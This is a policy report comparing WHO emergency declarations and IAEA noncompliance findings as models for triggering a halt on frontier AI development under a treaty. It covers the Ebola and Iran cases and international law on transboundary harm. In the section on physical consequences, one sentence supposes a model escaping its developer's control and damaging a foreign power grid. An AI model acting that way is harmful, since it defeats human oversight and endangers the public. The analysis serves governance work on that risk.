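# Declaring a Hazard or Finding a Violator: Two Models for Triggering a Halt in AI Development

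## What are the two kinds of finding, and how do they differ?

Several researchers have proposed international agreements to limit or halt the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Such an agreement needs a halt trigger, which is a condition, agreed in advance, that obliges the parties to stop specified AI development once the responsible body finds that it has been met. Two existing organisations show what such a finding might look like. The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a disease outbreak an international emergency without blaming anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, can find that a particular state has broken its promises about nuclear material.

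The choice between these models matters most when a system becomes dangerous even though its developers followed the rules. Suppose a treaty on advanced AI is in force, and a developer in one member state has registered its data centres, kept its new model within the computing limit, admitted inspectors and filed its test results on time. The latest tests show that the model can do AI research on its own, from choosing a question to writing and running the experiments and using what it learns to design a stronger model. The developer reports this promptly and intends to continue. Other governments fear that, with the model's help, its successors could improve faster than anyone can check whether they are safe.

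The treaty body might be allowed to order a halt only when it finds that a party broke a rule, or it might be allowed to act on a finding of danger alone. Under the first model, it has no grounds for a halt here, because the report that alarmed the other governments is also evidence that the developer complied. Under the second, it has to judge how dangerous the capability is, and then stop a company that did everything the treaty required.

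### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers make these systems in training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips process enormous amounts of data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. A capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can perform a specified dangerous or strategically important task. For AI research, evaluators might give the model an open problem, a computing budget and a deadline, and compare its work with that of human researchers. Success shows that the model can do the task, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, since better instructions or tools might have brought the ability out.

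Drafters can tie a halt to something easy to count or to something closer to the danger. A compute threshold sets a limit or reporting requirement based on the number of computing operations used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one plan that would prohibit training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and another that would set the limit at "unacceptable" risk. Inspectors could in principle count operations during a training run, but the count tracks danger only loosely. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on compute will not pause AI development, because better training data and algorithms would keep improving the models beneath the cap. The developer in the example stayed under its limit and still ended up with a model that does AI research. Catching that case requires a capability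 trigger, which is a halt trigger that depends on what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone broke a rule.

### Hazard declarations and violation findings

A hazard declaration officially determines that a dangerous condition exists, without deciding who is at fault. The WHO's version is the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) records that the Director-General declared one on 17 May 2026 over Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The declaration required no finding against either government.

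A violation finding is an official determination that a named party failed to meet an obligation it had accepted. States with a safeguards agreement must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors check it, and the agency calls a breach of these duties noncompliance. Its 35-member Board of Governors found Iran in noncompliance in June 2025 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

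Writers on AI governance already treat declaring a hazard and finding a violator as separate jobs, though a single body might do both. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts proposals for new AI bodies into seven models, including one for enforcing standards or restrictions and another for stabilisation and emergency response.

### Five points of comparison

The plainest difference is in what each body judges. The WHO judges a state of affairs in the world, and the definition of a PHEIC does not depend on anyone's conduct. IAEA inspectors compare conduct with a set of promises. The hazard and the violation can be very different, as they are in Iran's case. Iran holds 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% purity, a short technical step from weapons grade, and the head of the IAEA has warned that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Yet ABC News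 reported that the ground for the noncompliance finding was Iran's lack of cooperation with investigators. In the AI case, a hazard declaration would depend on what the model can do and what might follow from that, while a violation finding would depend on whether the developer, or the state responsible for it, did what it had promised.

The two organisations also put the decision in different hands. At the WHO, the Director-General alone decides, after consulting the affected governments and a committee of experts, though in the Ebola case he acted before convening the committee, which WHO (2026) described as a first. At the IAEA, inspectors report to the Board of Governors, where governments vote. The board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026 by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Neither definition requires this arrangement, and a treaty could instead let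 experts find violations and make governments vote on hazards. The present split makes some sense, since an outbreak may leave only days for a decision, while accusing a state has diplomatic consequences for the accuser. But this reasoning probably doesn't carry over neatly to AI, because a government told that its leading company's model is too dangerous to develop further is likely to take this as an accusation, however carefully the experts word it.

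The two findings also require different proof. A hazard declaration rests on a forecast: the health regulations define a public health risk as a "likelihood" of an event that may harm human populations. Somebody has to show that the danger is real enough, and missing information can count in favour of caution. For the AI developer, capability evaluations could show that the model does research by itself. A further argument would have to connect that ability to severe harm, and experts are likelier to disagree about that argument. A violation finding depends on what a party did and what the rules required of it at the time. Computing records that show a run above the permitted limit might be enough to prove a violation, without anyone having to judge whether the model is dangerous. Gaps in the evidence normally help the accused, but if the treaty makes cooperation a duty in its own right,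 refusing to answer can itself be the breach, as it was for Iran.

The two kinds of finding also differ in who must act. A hazard declaration can apply well beyond the place where the danger arose. When the WHO declares a PHEIC, it issues temporary recommendations, which may cover every other state as well as the one with the outbreak. A violation finding is aimed at one party. Under Article XII of the IAEA's statute, the board calls on the state in breach to remedy the breach "forthwith" and reports the matter to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. This difference could matter a great deal for AI. If one company has trained a model that does AI research, its competitors may be a few months behind with similar methods. They would be free to catch up and overtake it if the halt bound only the violator, whereas a halt based on the hazard could stop them all, including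 companies that have not yet built anything dangerous.

According to WHO's *International Health Regulations*, the regulations are legally binding on 196 countries, but they define the temporary recommendations that accompany a PHEIC as "non-binding advice". A halt trigger, by definition, obliges the parties to stop. The PHEIC is therefore a precedent for declaring a danger without blame, but not for forcing anyone to stop work because of one.

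Ending the measure raises a different problem under each model. A PHEIC ends when the event no longer fits the definition, and temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. An outbreak can end on its own, but an AI capability stays within reach once somebody has found out how to produce it, so a hazard-based halt on AI would have to end for some other reason, such as better safeguards. One of the proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would keep its prohibition in place until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. Some such exit seems necessary because broad restrictions give up the benefits of AI as well as the risks, and Finke notes that most proposals for limits envisage an end to them for this reason. A halt based on a violation is simpler to end, since the party can correct the violation, but the correction may have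 little to do with the danger. For example, a developer could remedy its breach by filing missing paperwork and still have the model.

### Danger without a breach, and a breach without danger

Neither kind of finding implies the other, so there are four possible situations. The table gives an AI example of each.

| | No violation | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A lawful but dangerous model: the developer obeys every rule and reports that its model can carry out AI research on its own. | A secret dangerous run: a laboratory hides a training run above the compute limit and obtains a model with the same ability. |
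| No hazard | Ordinary compliant work: a company trains a small translation model within the limits and files its report on time. | A late report on a harmless model: a company files the report on a speech-recognition system three weeks after the deadline. |

Compliant work on the translation model needs no response, and the secret run justifies action under either kind of finding. The other two cases show what a treaty loses if it relies on only one kind. A body that can only find violations can act against the company with the late report but not against the developer whose model does AI research. If the body could only declare hazards, it could stop that developer but could not respond to the late report. Late reports matter, though they may look clerical, because a body that judges danger depends on the information developers send it. If it tolerates small delays, it may learn of a dangerous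 model only after the next one is already in training.

The two findings are logically independent, but in practice they will often occur together. A laboratory that hides a training run presumably has a reason, and inspectors would be right to treat the secrecy as a sign of possible danger. But secrecy does not prove danger, since a company might hide a run to protect a commercial secret, and the model might turn out to be harmless.

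Drafters can also change which kind of finding a case requires. If the treaty forbids anyone to create a model that can do AI research unaided, the developer in the example becomes a violator as soon as its tests show that the model can do so. The body would still have to establish that the model has this ability, which requires much the same technical judgement as a hazard declaration. The ban would also give the developer a reason not to run the tests.

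### The root of the distinction in international law

International lawyers faced this division long before anyone proposed an AI treaty. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law, had worked since 1955 on the responsibility of states for wrongful acts. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, explains that this work left out lawful, careful conduct that still does significant harm abroad. In 1978 the commission opened a separate topic for such cases, and in 2001 it adopted a text on each subject. The *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law) hold a state responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation that bound it at the time, and require it to cease the act if the act is continuing. The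 *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Centre for International Law) cover "activities not prohibited by international law" that risk significant harm to other countries through their physical consequences. The state where the activity takes place must take all appropriate measures to prevent that harm, or at least to minimise the risk.

The attribution requirement is hard to meet for AI because private companies build most frontier systems. A company's conduct counts as its government's only in particular circumstances, such as when the company exercises governmental authority or acts on the government's instructions. A treaty can avoid this problem by requiring each state to control the developers on its territory, so that the state itself breaches the treaty if it fails to control them.

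The articles on prevention come much closer to the opening example. The International Law Commission (2001) explained that an activity may be harmless when it begins and fall under the articles later. Its example was a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous, and it added that new scientific knowledge might reveal a previously unknown weakness. A model whose abilities are discovered only in testing seems similar. The commission measured risk by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so operators cannot escape the articles by underestimating the danger. A low probability of disaster is enough for the articles to apply. The commission also decided against a fixed list of hazardous activities, partly because changing technology would soon make it outdated. Anyone listing dangerous AI capabilities will face the same problem.

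Still, these articles would not deliver a halt. Other states must be consulted but cannot veto the activity. During consultations, they can ask the state of origin to suspend the activity "for a reasonable period" where appropriate. If the talks fail, the state of origin may still authorise the activity under the Centre for International Law's text, provided that it takes the other states' interests into account. It may also withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, which for a frontier model could be most of what an outside assessor wants to see. These limits are deliberate. Pemmaraju quotes the first special rapporteur on the topic, Robert Quentin-Baxter, who wanted regimes that would regulate dangerous activities "without recourse to prohibition".

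By restricting the articles to physical consequences, the commission excluded harm that flows from "an intervening policy decision". A weapons stockpile therefore falls under the articles because it might explode by accident, not because a government might use it in war. By the same reasoning, the articles might cover a model that escapes its developer's control and damages a foreign power grid, but probably not one that a government deliberately uses against a rival.

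The commission's two subjects are connected. According to the International Law Commission, a state that neglects its duty of prevention can incur responsibility for the neglect, even though the underlying activity remains lawful. If an AI treaty contained a similar duty, the developer's government in the opening example would not break a rule just because the model turned out to be dangerous, but it might well break one if it then did nothing.

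## How does the World Health Organization declare an emergency, and how well has it worked?

A government violates its obligations if it fails to report an outbreak on its territory, although the outbreak itself is not a violation. The WHO's emergency procedure depends on this duty to report because WHO experts cannot enter a country to investigate without its government's agreement.

The duty comes from the International Health Regulations (IHR). Until 2005 these covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so they did not apply to SARS, a new respiratory disease that spread internationally in 2002 and 2003. Governments then rewrote the regulations to cover all health hazards. COVID-19 led to another overhaul, adopted on 1 June 2024 by the World Health Assembly, the meeting of the WHO's member states. *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* (Phelan and Gostin, 2025) calls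 it the most significant reform since 2005. States may reject amendments, and according to WHO the new text, in force since 19 September 2025, applies to 182 of the 196 countries party to the regulations.

### From a first report to a declaration

The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) contains the amended regulations. Annex 2 gives national health officials a test for deciding what to report. One case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza is always enough. For any other event that might matter abroad, including a cluster of severe respiratory illness with no known cause, officials ask four questions:

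1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The threshold is deliberately low. Officials may rate an event as serious before anyone has fallen ill, and enquiries from foreign journalists can be enough for a yes to the fourth question. But the 24 hours begin only after the assessment, and national authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent report, so about three days can lawfully pass after the news reaches the capital. No deadline can cover the earlier weeks in which a clinic may mistake a new disease for a familiar one.

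The WHO may use reports from sources other than the government, although it must ask the government to verify them before acting. The government then has 24 hours to send a first reply and whatever information it has. The WHO must also offer to help assess the risk, which can mean sending experts. If the government declines the offer and the risk is great enough, the WHO should tell other countries what it knows.

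Before declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General consults the affected government. If they agree that the event is a PHEIC, Article 12 requires him to ask the Emergency Committee, a panel of experts he selects for the event, which temporary recommendations to issue. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is a PHEIC. The affected state can present its case to the committee but cannot postpone the meeting. The committee should include an expert nominated by that state. The committee's advice is one of five factors the Director-General must consider, along with the state's information, the Annex 2 test, the scientific evidence, and an assessment of the risks to health and international traffic.

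Under the 2024 amendments, the Director-General must also decide whether a PHEIC is a "pandemic emergency", a higher level that applies only to communicable diseases. The event must meet four conditions. The first three are that the disease is, or is at high risk of, spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. The fourth is that it requires rapid international action involving the whole of government and society.

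Some of these steps bind the states or the Director-General, and others do not:

| Step | Who acts | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Report a possible PHEIC within 24 hours of assessing it | Affected state | Yes |
| Answer a request for verification within 24 hours | Affected state | Yes |
| Accept WHO help in assessing the outbreak | Affected state | No |
| Consult the affected state before declaring | Director-General | Yes |
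| Follow the Emergency Committee's advice | Director-General | No |
| Issue temporary recommendations after declaring | Director-General | Yes |
| Follow the temporary recommendations | All states | No |
| Justify to the WHO any extra measure that blocks travel or trade, or delays it by more than 24 hours | State imposing it | Yes |
| Drop such a measure after the WHO asks for a rethink | State imposing it | No |

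Under this procedure, states mainly have to share information, and they remain free to decide how to respond to the emergency. Even the binding duties are weakly enforced. States settle disputes by negotiation, and arbitration is compulsory only for those that have accepted it in advance. The 2024 amendments created a committee of all the parties to oversee implementation, but the World Health Assembly required it to work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" manner. Phelan and Gostin list compliance among the most contentious subjects in negotiations that nearly collapsed. A government that conceals an outbreak violates the regulations, but no body has the power to formally find it in violation and penalize it.

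### The Ebola declaration of 17 May 2026

On 15 May 2026 the health ministries of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda declared outbreaks of Ebola disease, after tests in both countries confirmed the Bundibugyo virus, one of several that cause it. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a PHEIC on 17 May. WHO's *Ebola outbreak in Africa* dates the Emergency Committee's first meeting to 19 May.

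As of 16 May, WHO knew of only eight laboratory-confirmed cases in Ituri, a province in the north-east of the DRC, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Uganda's capital, Kampala, had two confirmed cases, one of them fatal. Both patients had travelled from the DRC but had no apparent link to each other, which suggested that many more people were infected than anyone had counted. Eight of the first 13 samples from the DRC had tested positive, and at least four health workers had died with symptoms that suggested the disease.

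Tedros addressed each of the three parts of the PHEIC definition. He judged the event extraordinary because the outbreak was probably much larger than reported, the region had armed conflict and a highly mobile population, and no approved vaccine or treatment existed for this virus. The Kampala cases showed that the virus had already spread internationally. The two countries also needed outside help to find out how far it had spread and to contain it. Much of this argument rested on what health officials did not know, and Tedros treated that uncertainty as a reason to act.

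The same considerations explain why Tedros hurried, but he also needed a legal basis for declaring before the committee had met. He cited the paragraph of Article 12 that covers cases where he and the affected governments agree, and he thanked both governments for their "frankness" about the risk to others. Under that paragraph, the committee advises on recommendations. His approach is open to the objection that Article 12 also tells the Director-General to consider the committee's advice in deciding whether an event is a PHEIC, which he cannot do before it has given any. The objection had no practical effect here because the committee agreed with him, as WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records.

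By going first, Tedros brought the declaration forward by about two days. He published interim advice with it, and the formal temporary recommendations followed on 22 May. In those few days, the count of suspected cases in the DRC tripled to 746, with 85 confirmed cases across both countries, according to a WHO update (2026). Some of that increase must have come from a more thorough search for cases.

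Six months after the declaration, the results differed sharply between the two countries it named. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), on the August review, commended Uganda for controlling the disease quickly, with no new cases found since 16 July. In the DRC the epidemic was still growing. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 11,613 confirmed cases there, including 5,678 deaths, by 17 November. The committee met for the third time that day, and on 18 November Tedros kept the emergency in force. By 24 November the DRC had reported more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). The new recommendations called for faster trials of vaccines and treatments and more action where transmission was rising.

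Blaming the declaration for those deaths would be unfair. WHO declared the emergency two days after the ministries confirmed the outbreaks, about as fast as the procedure allows. However, hundreds of people were probably infected by then, so the harmful delay came before WHO had anything to decide. WHO named insecurity as the greatest obstacle to the response, and 452 of the 720 deaths in the three weeks before the November review happened outside treatment centres. Uganda's success also shows that containment was possible where a government could reach the patients. It is hard to say how much the declaration contributed to that success, since Uganda had its own good reasons to act quickly.

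### Earlier emergencies

The Bundibugyo declaration was at least the ninth since the current system began.

| Emergency | Declared | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 2009 | August 2010 |
| Polio | May 2014 | In force |
| Ebola, West Africa | August 2014 | March 2016 |
| Zika | February 2016 | November 2016 |
| Ebola, eastern DRC | July 2019 | June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | January 2020 | May 2023 |
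| Mpox | July 2022 | May 2023 |
| Mpox | August 2024 | September 2025 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo), DRC and Uganda | May 2026 | In force |

The West African Ebola epidemic did the most damage to the WHO's reputation. Its Guinea office reported the outbreak in March 2014, but Director-General Margaret Chan did not declare an emergency until August, when the virus had spread through Liberia and Sierra Leone and reached Nigeria. More than 11,000 people died. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies*, a 2015 critique, proposed making a need for outside help a primary condition for declaring a PHEIC, because a test that prioritises case numbers can miss a threat until it is already an epidemic. Annex 2 does count a need for assistance as evidence of serious impact, but that supplies only one of the two yes answers needed. The WHO already knew about the outbreak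 in March, so a better reporting test would not have removed the main delay.

The polio emergency has the opposite problem. According to *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014*, Chan declared it in May 2014 because wild poliovirus was spreading between countries. The polio committee has reviewed it ever since, and WHO published the statement of its 44th meeting in March 2026. The regulations don't allow temporary recommendations to continue past the second annual World Health Assembly after a declaration, but they set no such limit on the emergency itself. There may be sound reasons to keep up the pressure on a disease that is close to eradication, but it is hard to call an event extraordinary after 12 years.

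The COVID-19 committee's 15 members met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and again on 30 January, according to Jee (2020), a member, in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*. At the first meeting the committee found that the virus was passing between people, but its members were divided, and Tedros did not declare an emergency. A week later the committee recommended a declaration, citing the additional cases in other countries, and he made it the same day. The delay probably mattered less than what followed, since many governments did little until March.

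Two years later, in July 2022, Tedros declared an emergency over mpox without his expert committee's agreement. Mpox is a viral disease that was then spreading in countries with no previous outbreaks. The committee had advised against a declaration at its first meeting, partly because few patients needed hospital treatment, and could not reach a consensus at its second meeting that July. Tedros had followed the committee every time before. The episode shows that the Director-General can decide alone in practice, which bears on the later question of who should make such decisions about AI.

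### How consistently has the WHO applied its own test?

Hemmat, Amri and Klein (2025) concluded in *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* that Emergency Committees had applied the PHEIC criteria inconsistently. They analysed all 101 statements that the committees issued on ten events between April 2009 and November 2023. Seven of the events became PHEICs. One author coded each statement by hand, without preset categories, and all three then agreed on the main themes.

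Missing information, for example, has sometimes counted in favor of a declaration and sometimes against one. The committee on H1N1 influenza recommended a declaration at its first meeting despite large gaps in the data, and the Zika committee cited "considerable gaps in knowledge" as a reason for one. But the committee on MERS, a respiratory disease that emerged in the Middle East, advised against a declaration partly because nobody had established sustained transmission between people. For COVID-19, proof of such transmission did not at first lead to a declaration.

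The clearest case is the 2018–2020 Ebola epidemic in the eastern DRC. At three meetings, the committee advised against declaring an emergency. It acknowledged that the outbreak was extraordinary and that cases in Uganda amounted to international spread, but argued that formal recommendations would not improve the response. A month after the third meeting, it changed its advice, citing the first case in Goma, a city of two million people, and adding that the world needed to take notice. The PHEIC definition mentions neither the usefulness of recommendations nor the world's attention. Hemmat and colleagues found in the COVID-19 statements that the committee also favoured prolonging that emergency partly to keep attention on the disease.

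The committee's reasoning in those meetings is understandable, because an expert who believes that a declaration will bring travel bans and little money has a reason to advise against it even if the outbreak meets the definition. But when no declaration is made, outsiders cannot assume that the committee judged the danger to be small. Officials who have to decide both whether a hazard exists and whether announcing it would help will probably let their view of the announcement influence their judgement of the hazard.

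Hemmat and colleagues also found improvement. The average statement grew from 1,020 words before COVID-19 to 2,992 words afterwards, and the committee on mpox in 2022 was the first to discuss all three parts of the definition openly and set out its members' disagreements. This evidence is limited because only two of the ten events fall in the later period. Hemmat and colleagues also acknowledge that they relied on published statements, so some early decisions may have been better reasoned than they appear. They did not test whether the decisions were correct.

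### An alarm with one setting

In January 2020 the COVID-19 committee objected to the "restrictive and binary nature" of the procedure. Members had to judge that an event either was or was not a PHEIC, and had no official way to express serious concern short of a full declaration. This tends to favor waiting when a committee is divided, because members who think an outbreak will probably become an emergency, but has not yet become one, have to vote with those who see no great danger.

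The 2024 amendments added the pandemic emergency in response to this criticism. It lets the Director-General distinguish a disease like COVID-19 from a dangerous regional outbreak. EMPHNET's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that in August he again found the Ebola epidemic to be a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. However, the new level is above a PHEIC, and the committee in January 2020 was still deciding whether the outbreak was a PHEIC at all. A committee in the same position today would still face a yes-or-no choice. The higher level also changes little in law, since the regulations attach nearly all the same powers and duties to an ordinary PHEIC, and the recommendations are only advice in both cases.

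Hemmat and colleagues also worry that the two definitions overlap. Both include international spread as a criterion, and without an agreed interpretation, the old inconsistency could reappear at a second level. They suggest reserving "extraordinary" for pandemic emergencies and applying "unusual or unexpected" to ordinary PHEICs, which would probably require another amendment.

Governments also discussed a regional alert during the negotiations but did not adopt one. Africa already had its own, because in 2022 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, gained the power to declare a "public health emergency of continental security". *From PHEIC to PHECs* describes this power as a pivotal development for the continent. Africa CDC first used it on 13 August 2024, over mpox, and the WHO declared a PHEIC the next day. The WHO had already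 called its committee meeting by then, so the timing does not show that Africa CDC forced its decision. In May 2026 Africa CDC made its declaration a day after the WHO.

A second emergency declaration may help when the first is slow or when distant governments are not interested. It also gives governments two sets of criteria to follow, and the African criteria are less settled. Africa CDC's statute does not define what counts as an emergency, so in 2024 its advisers drew up their own tests, which included public fear and economic impact.

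### Hidden outbreaks and closed borders

Governments have a reason to keep an outbreak quiet, because a country that reports one can lose tourists and export markets within days, whether or not the disease spreads. The regulations therefore require the WHO to keep much of what a state tells it confidential until there is a PHEIC, confirmed international spread or another pressing need to share it. The fourth question in Annex 2 also counts the risk of travel or trade restrictions as a reason to report.

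The best-known case of concealment is China's handling of SARS. The first patients fell ill in November 2002, but the WHO received no official report until February 2003. In April, the Chinese government dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing over the handling of the outbreak. Economic worries were probably one motive for the silence, but censorship and officials' fear of their superiors would also explain it. Nobody can say how common such cases are, because successful concealment goes undetected. There is therefore much better evidence that governments sometimes hide outbreaks than for any estimate of how often they do so for fear of restrictions.

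Firmer evidence shows that honest reporting can harm a country. In November 2021, scientists in southern Africa identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and South Africa reported it promptly. Within days, dozens of countries had restricted travel from the region, against WHO advice. South African officials complained that other countries were punishing them for good science. Other governments could reasonably have concluded that reporting late was safer.

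Other countries have ignored such advice before. During the West African Ebola epidemic, Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to people from the worst-affected countries. In January 2020 the WHO advised against travel restrictions when it declared the COVID-19 emergency, and the next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. Hemmat and colleagues found that the WHO advised against travel or trade restrictions in its statements on all eight pre-COVID-19 events they studied. In May 2026 the WHO again told states not to close their borders over Ebola, arguing that closures have "no basis in science" and push travellers towards unmonitored crossings.

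Article 43 lets states go further than the WHO advises if their measures have a scientific basis and are no more restrictive than reasonable alternatives. If a measure significantly disrupts traffic, the state must notify the WHO within 48 hours. Governments may also doubt the WHO's advice. New Zealand closed its borders early in the COVID-19 pandemic and kept deaths very low for a long time, so officials elsewhere had some reason to think that the WHO was too hostile to restrictions. The travel recommendations issued between 2009 and 2023 were also often hard to interpret or to connect with states' legal obligations, according to a study by Worsnop and co-authors that Hemmat and colleagues cite.

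Phelan and Gostin list unclear rules on travel restrictions among the gaps that remain after the 2024 amendments, and they warn that such restrictions could delay reporting. Although the WHO can declare an emergency without blaming the affected country, it cannot stop other governments from treating that country as the source of the danger.

The no-blame approach would be harder to maintain if the hazard were a government's own decisions. BMJ Group's *Experts call for global collaboration* reports a proposal to declare a PHEIC over recent changes in US health policy, on the grounds that they have greatly increased the risk of diseases spreading internationally. Its proponents say this risk is the overriding consideration, and the regulations define disease "irrespective of origin or source". But the proponents concede that the WHO has never declared an emergency over one country's political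 actions, and that doing so could provoke a further American backlash.

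## How does the International Atomic Energy Agency find a state in noncompliance, and what follows?

A secret nuclear weapons programme, unlike an outbreak, is always deliberate, so the IAEA has less reason than the WHO to avoid blame. Its procedure ends in an accusation against a named government, but the agency can accuse a state only of breaking obligations that the state has already accepted.

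Most states make the promise under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and obliges every other party to forgo nuclear weapons and to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow a standard text from 1972, INFCIRC/153. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept safeguards only on particular facilities and materials. North Korea joined in 1985 but took more than six years to conclude its agreement, although the treaty allowed 18 months. Findlay (2015) points out in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* that the IAEA could not find North Korea in breach of the treaty for this delay. The agency checks only whether states comply with their safeguards agreements, and the treaty has no compliance procedure of its own.

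### From a declaration to a discrepancy

Inspectors check a state's declaration of its nuclear material by auditing accounts, measuring and sampling material, and fitting seals and cameras. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2020), explains that the agency has to verify that a declaration is both correct and complete. Correctness is easier to verify because inspectors know where to look. Before 1991 they concentrated on declared material and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. Since 1997 the IAEA has offered states an Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

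A small inconsistency in North Korea's first declaration, submitted in May 1992, started a crisis. Inspectors analysed the plutonium the government had declared and found that the dates did not match its account, which pointed to at least one earlier, undeclared round of plutonium separation. According to Findlay, the difference in quantity was at first only 60 grams, less than the 100 grams that technically counts as a discrepancy. Safeguards staff debated whether to tell the Director General, Hans Blix, and did so because they suspected that North Korea had more.

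Blix asked to see two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the agency's Board of Governors looked at American satellite images, the first US intelligence anyone had shared with it. The Board called access to the sites "essential and urgent". North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in noncompliance, less than a year after the country's safeguards agreement had taken effect.

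Few discrepancies lead to a finding of noncompliance. The head of safeguards sends the Director General a list of them every month, and most have ordinary explanations such as broken equipment. Inspectors try to resolve them with the plant's operator or national officials, which avoids embarrassing the state over an innocent mistake or the agency over its own.

### What Article XII.C requires

For the cases that remain, Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute lays down a sequence:

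1. The inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board.
3. The Board decides whether noncompliance has occurred and, if so, calls on the state to remedy it at once.
4. The Board reports the noncompliance to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
5. If the state does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the agency's assistance, ask for the return of materials and equipment, or suspend the state's rights as a member.

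The first four steps are mandatory. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out that the statute uses the word "shall" for each, so in theory the process is automatic. But Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, examined all eight cases that the agency's staff had brought to the Board by 2015 and found that none had followed the path in the statute.

Nobody has agreed on a definition of noncompliance. The Director General also has some choice about when to write to the Board and how to word the letter. In 2003 the agency's lawyers advised Mohamed ElBaradei, who then held the post, that he did not have to use the word "noncompliance". He preferred "breach", saying that he did not want to prejudice the Board's decision. The Board prefers consensus to voting and usually asks for more information before deciding. It generally meets five times a year,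 according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024), so each request for another report can delay a decision by months.

The Board considers more than whether a state broke its agreement. Peter Jenkins, who represented Britain on the Board during the first Iran case, argues in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible* (2010) that the Board's main concern has been whether the Security Council needs to know about a breach. That depends on whether the breach has implications for international peace and security. In the five findings he examined, the undeclared work was connected in some way to producing fissile material, which can fuel a bomb. Inspectors had also reported evidence of deliberate concealment and at least some grounds to suspect that the state wanted the capacity to make weapons, though the Board did not require proof of a plan to build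 them.

If Jenkins is right, a violation finding includes a judgement about danger. The Board would need to find a breach, but it would also consider how much harm the breach might cause before deciding whether to act. Hesitant governments could then vote no either because they doubt there was a breach or because they think it would do little harm.

### When the agency cannot verify

Inspectors usually have little chance of obtaining the evidence needed to prove that a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement therefore lets the Board report a state to the Security Council and others without that proof, if it concludes that inspectors are "not able to verify" that all the material required to be under safeguards has stayed out of weapons.

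Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, traces this wording to the committee that negotiated the standard agreement. Its members doubted that a real case would be clear-cut, and they wanted the Board to be able to act on strong suspicion. Another paragraph of the agreement refers to diversion for "purposes unknown", so the agency does not have to show what the state wanted the material for.

These provisions shift much of the burden of proof onto the state. Carlson explains that when a state has failed to declare material, the agency initially presumes that the failure may be part of a plan to divert it, and the state has to satisfy the agency that it was not. He also considers a refusal to cooperate serious enough to justify a finding of noncompliance, even if the agency has reached no conclusion about diversion. An AI treaty might adopt the same rule for developers who deny inspectors access.

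Paragraph 19 also protects the state by requiring the Board to give it "every reasonable opportunity" to offer reassurance. According to Carlson, the Board cannot infer diversion merely because it doesn't know what some material was for; it needs enough evidence to think diversion more likely than not. That test is stricter than a literal reading of "not able to verify", and governments have never settled which one applies.

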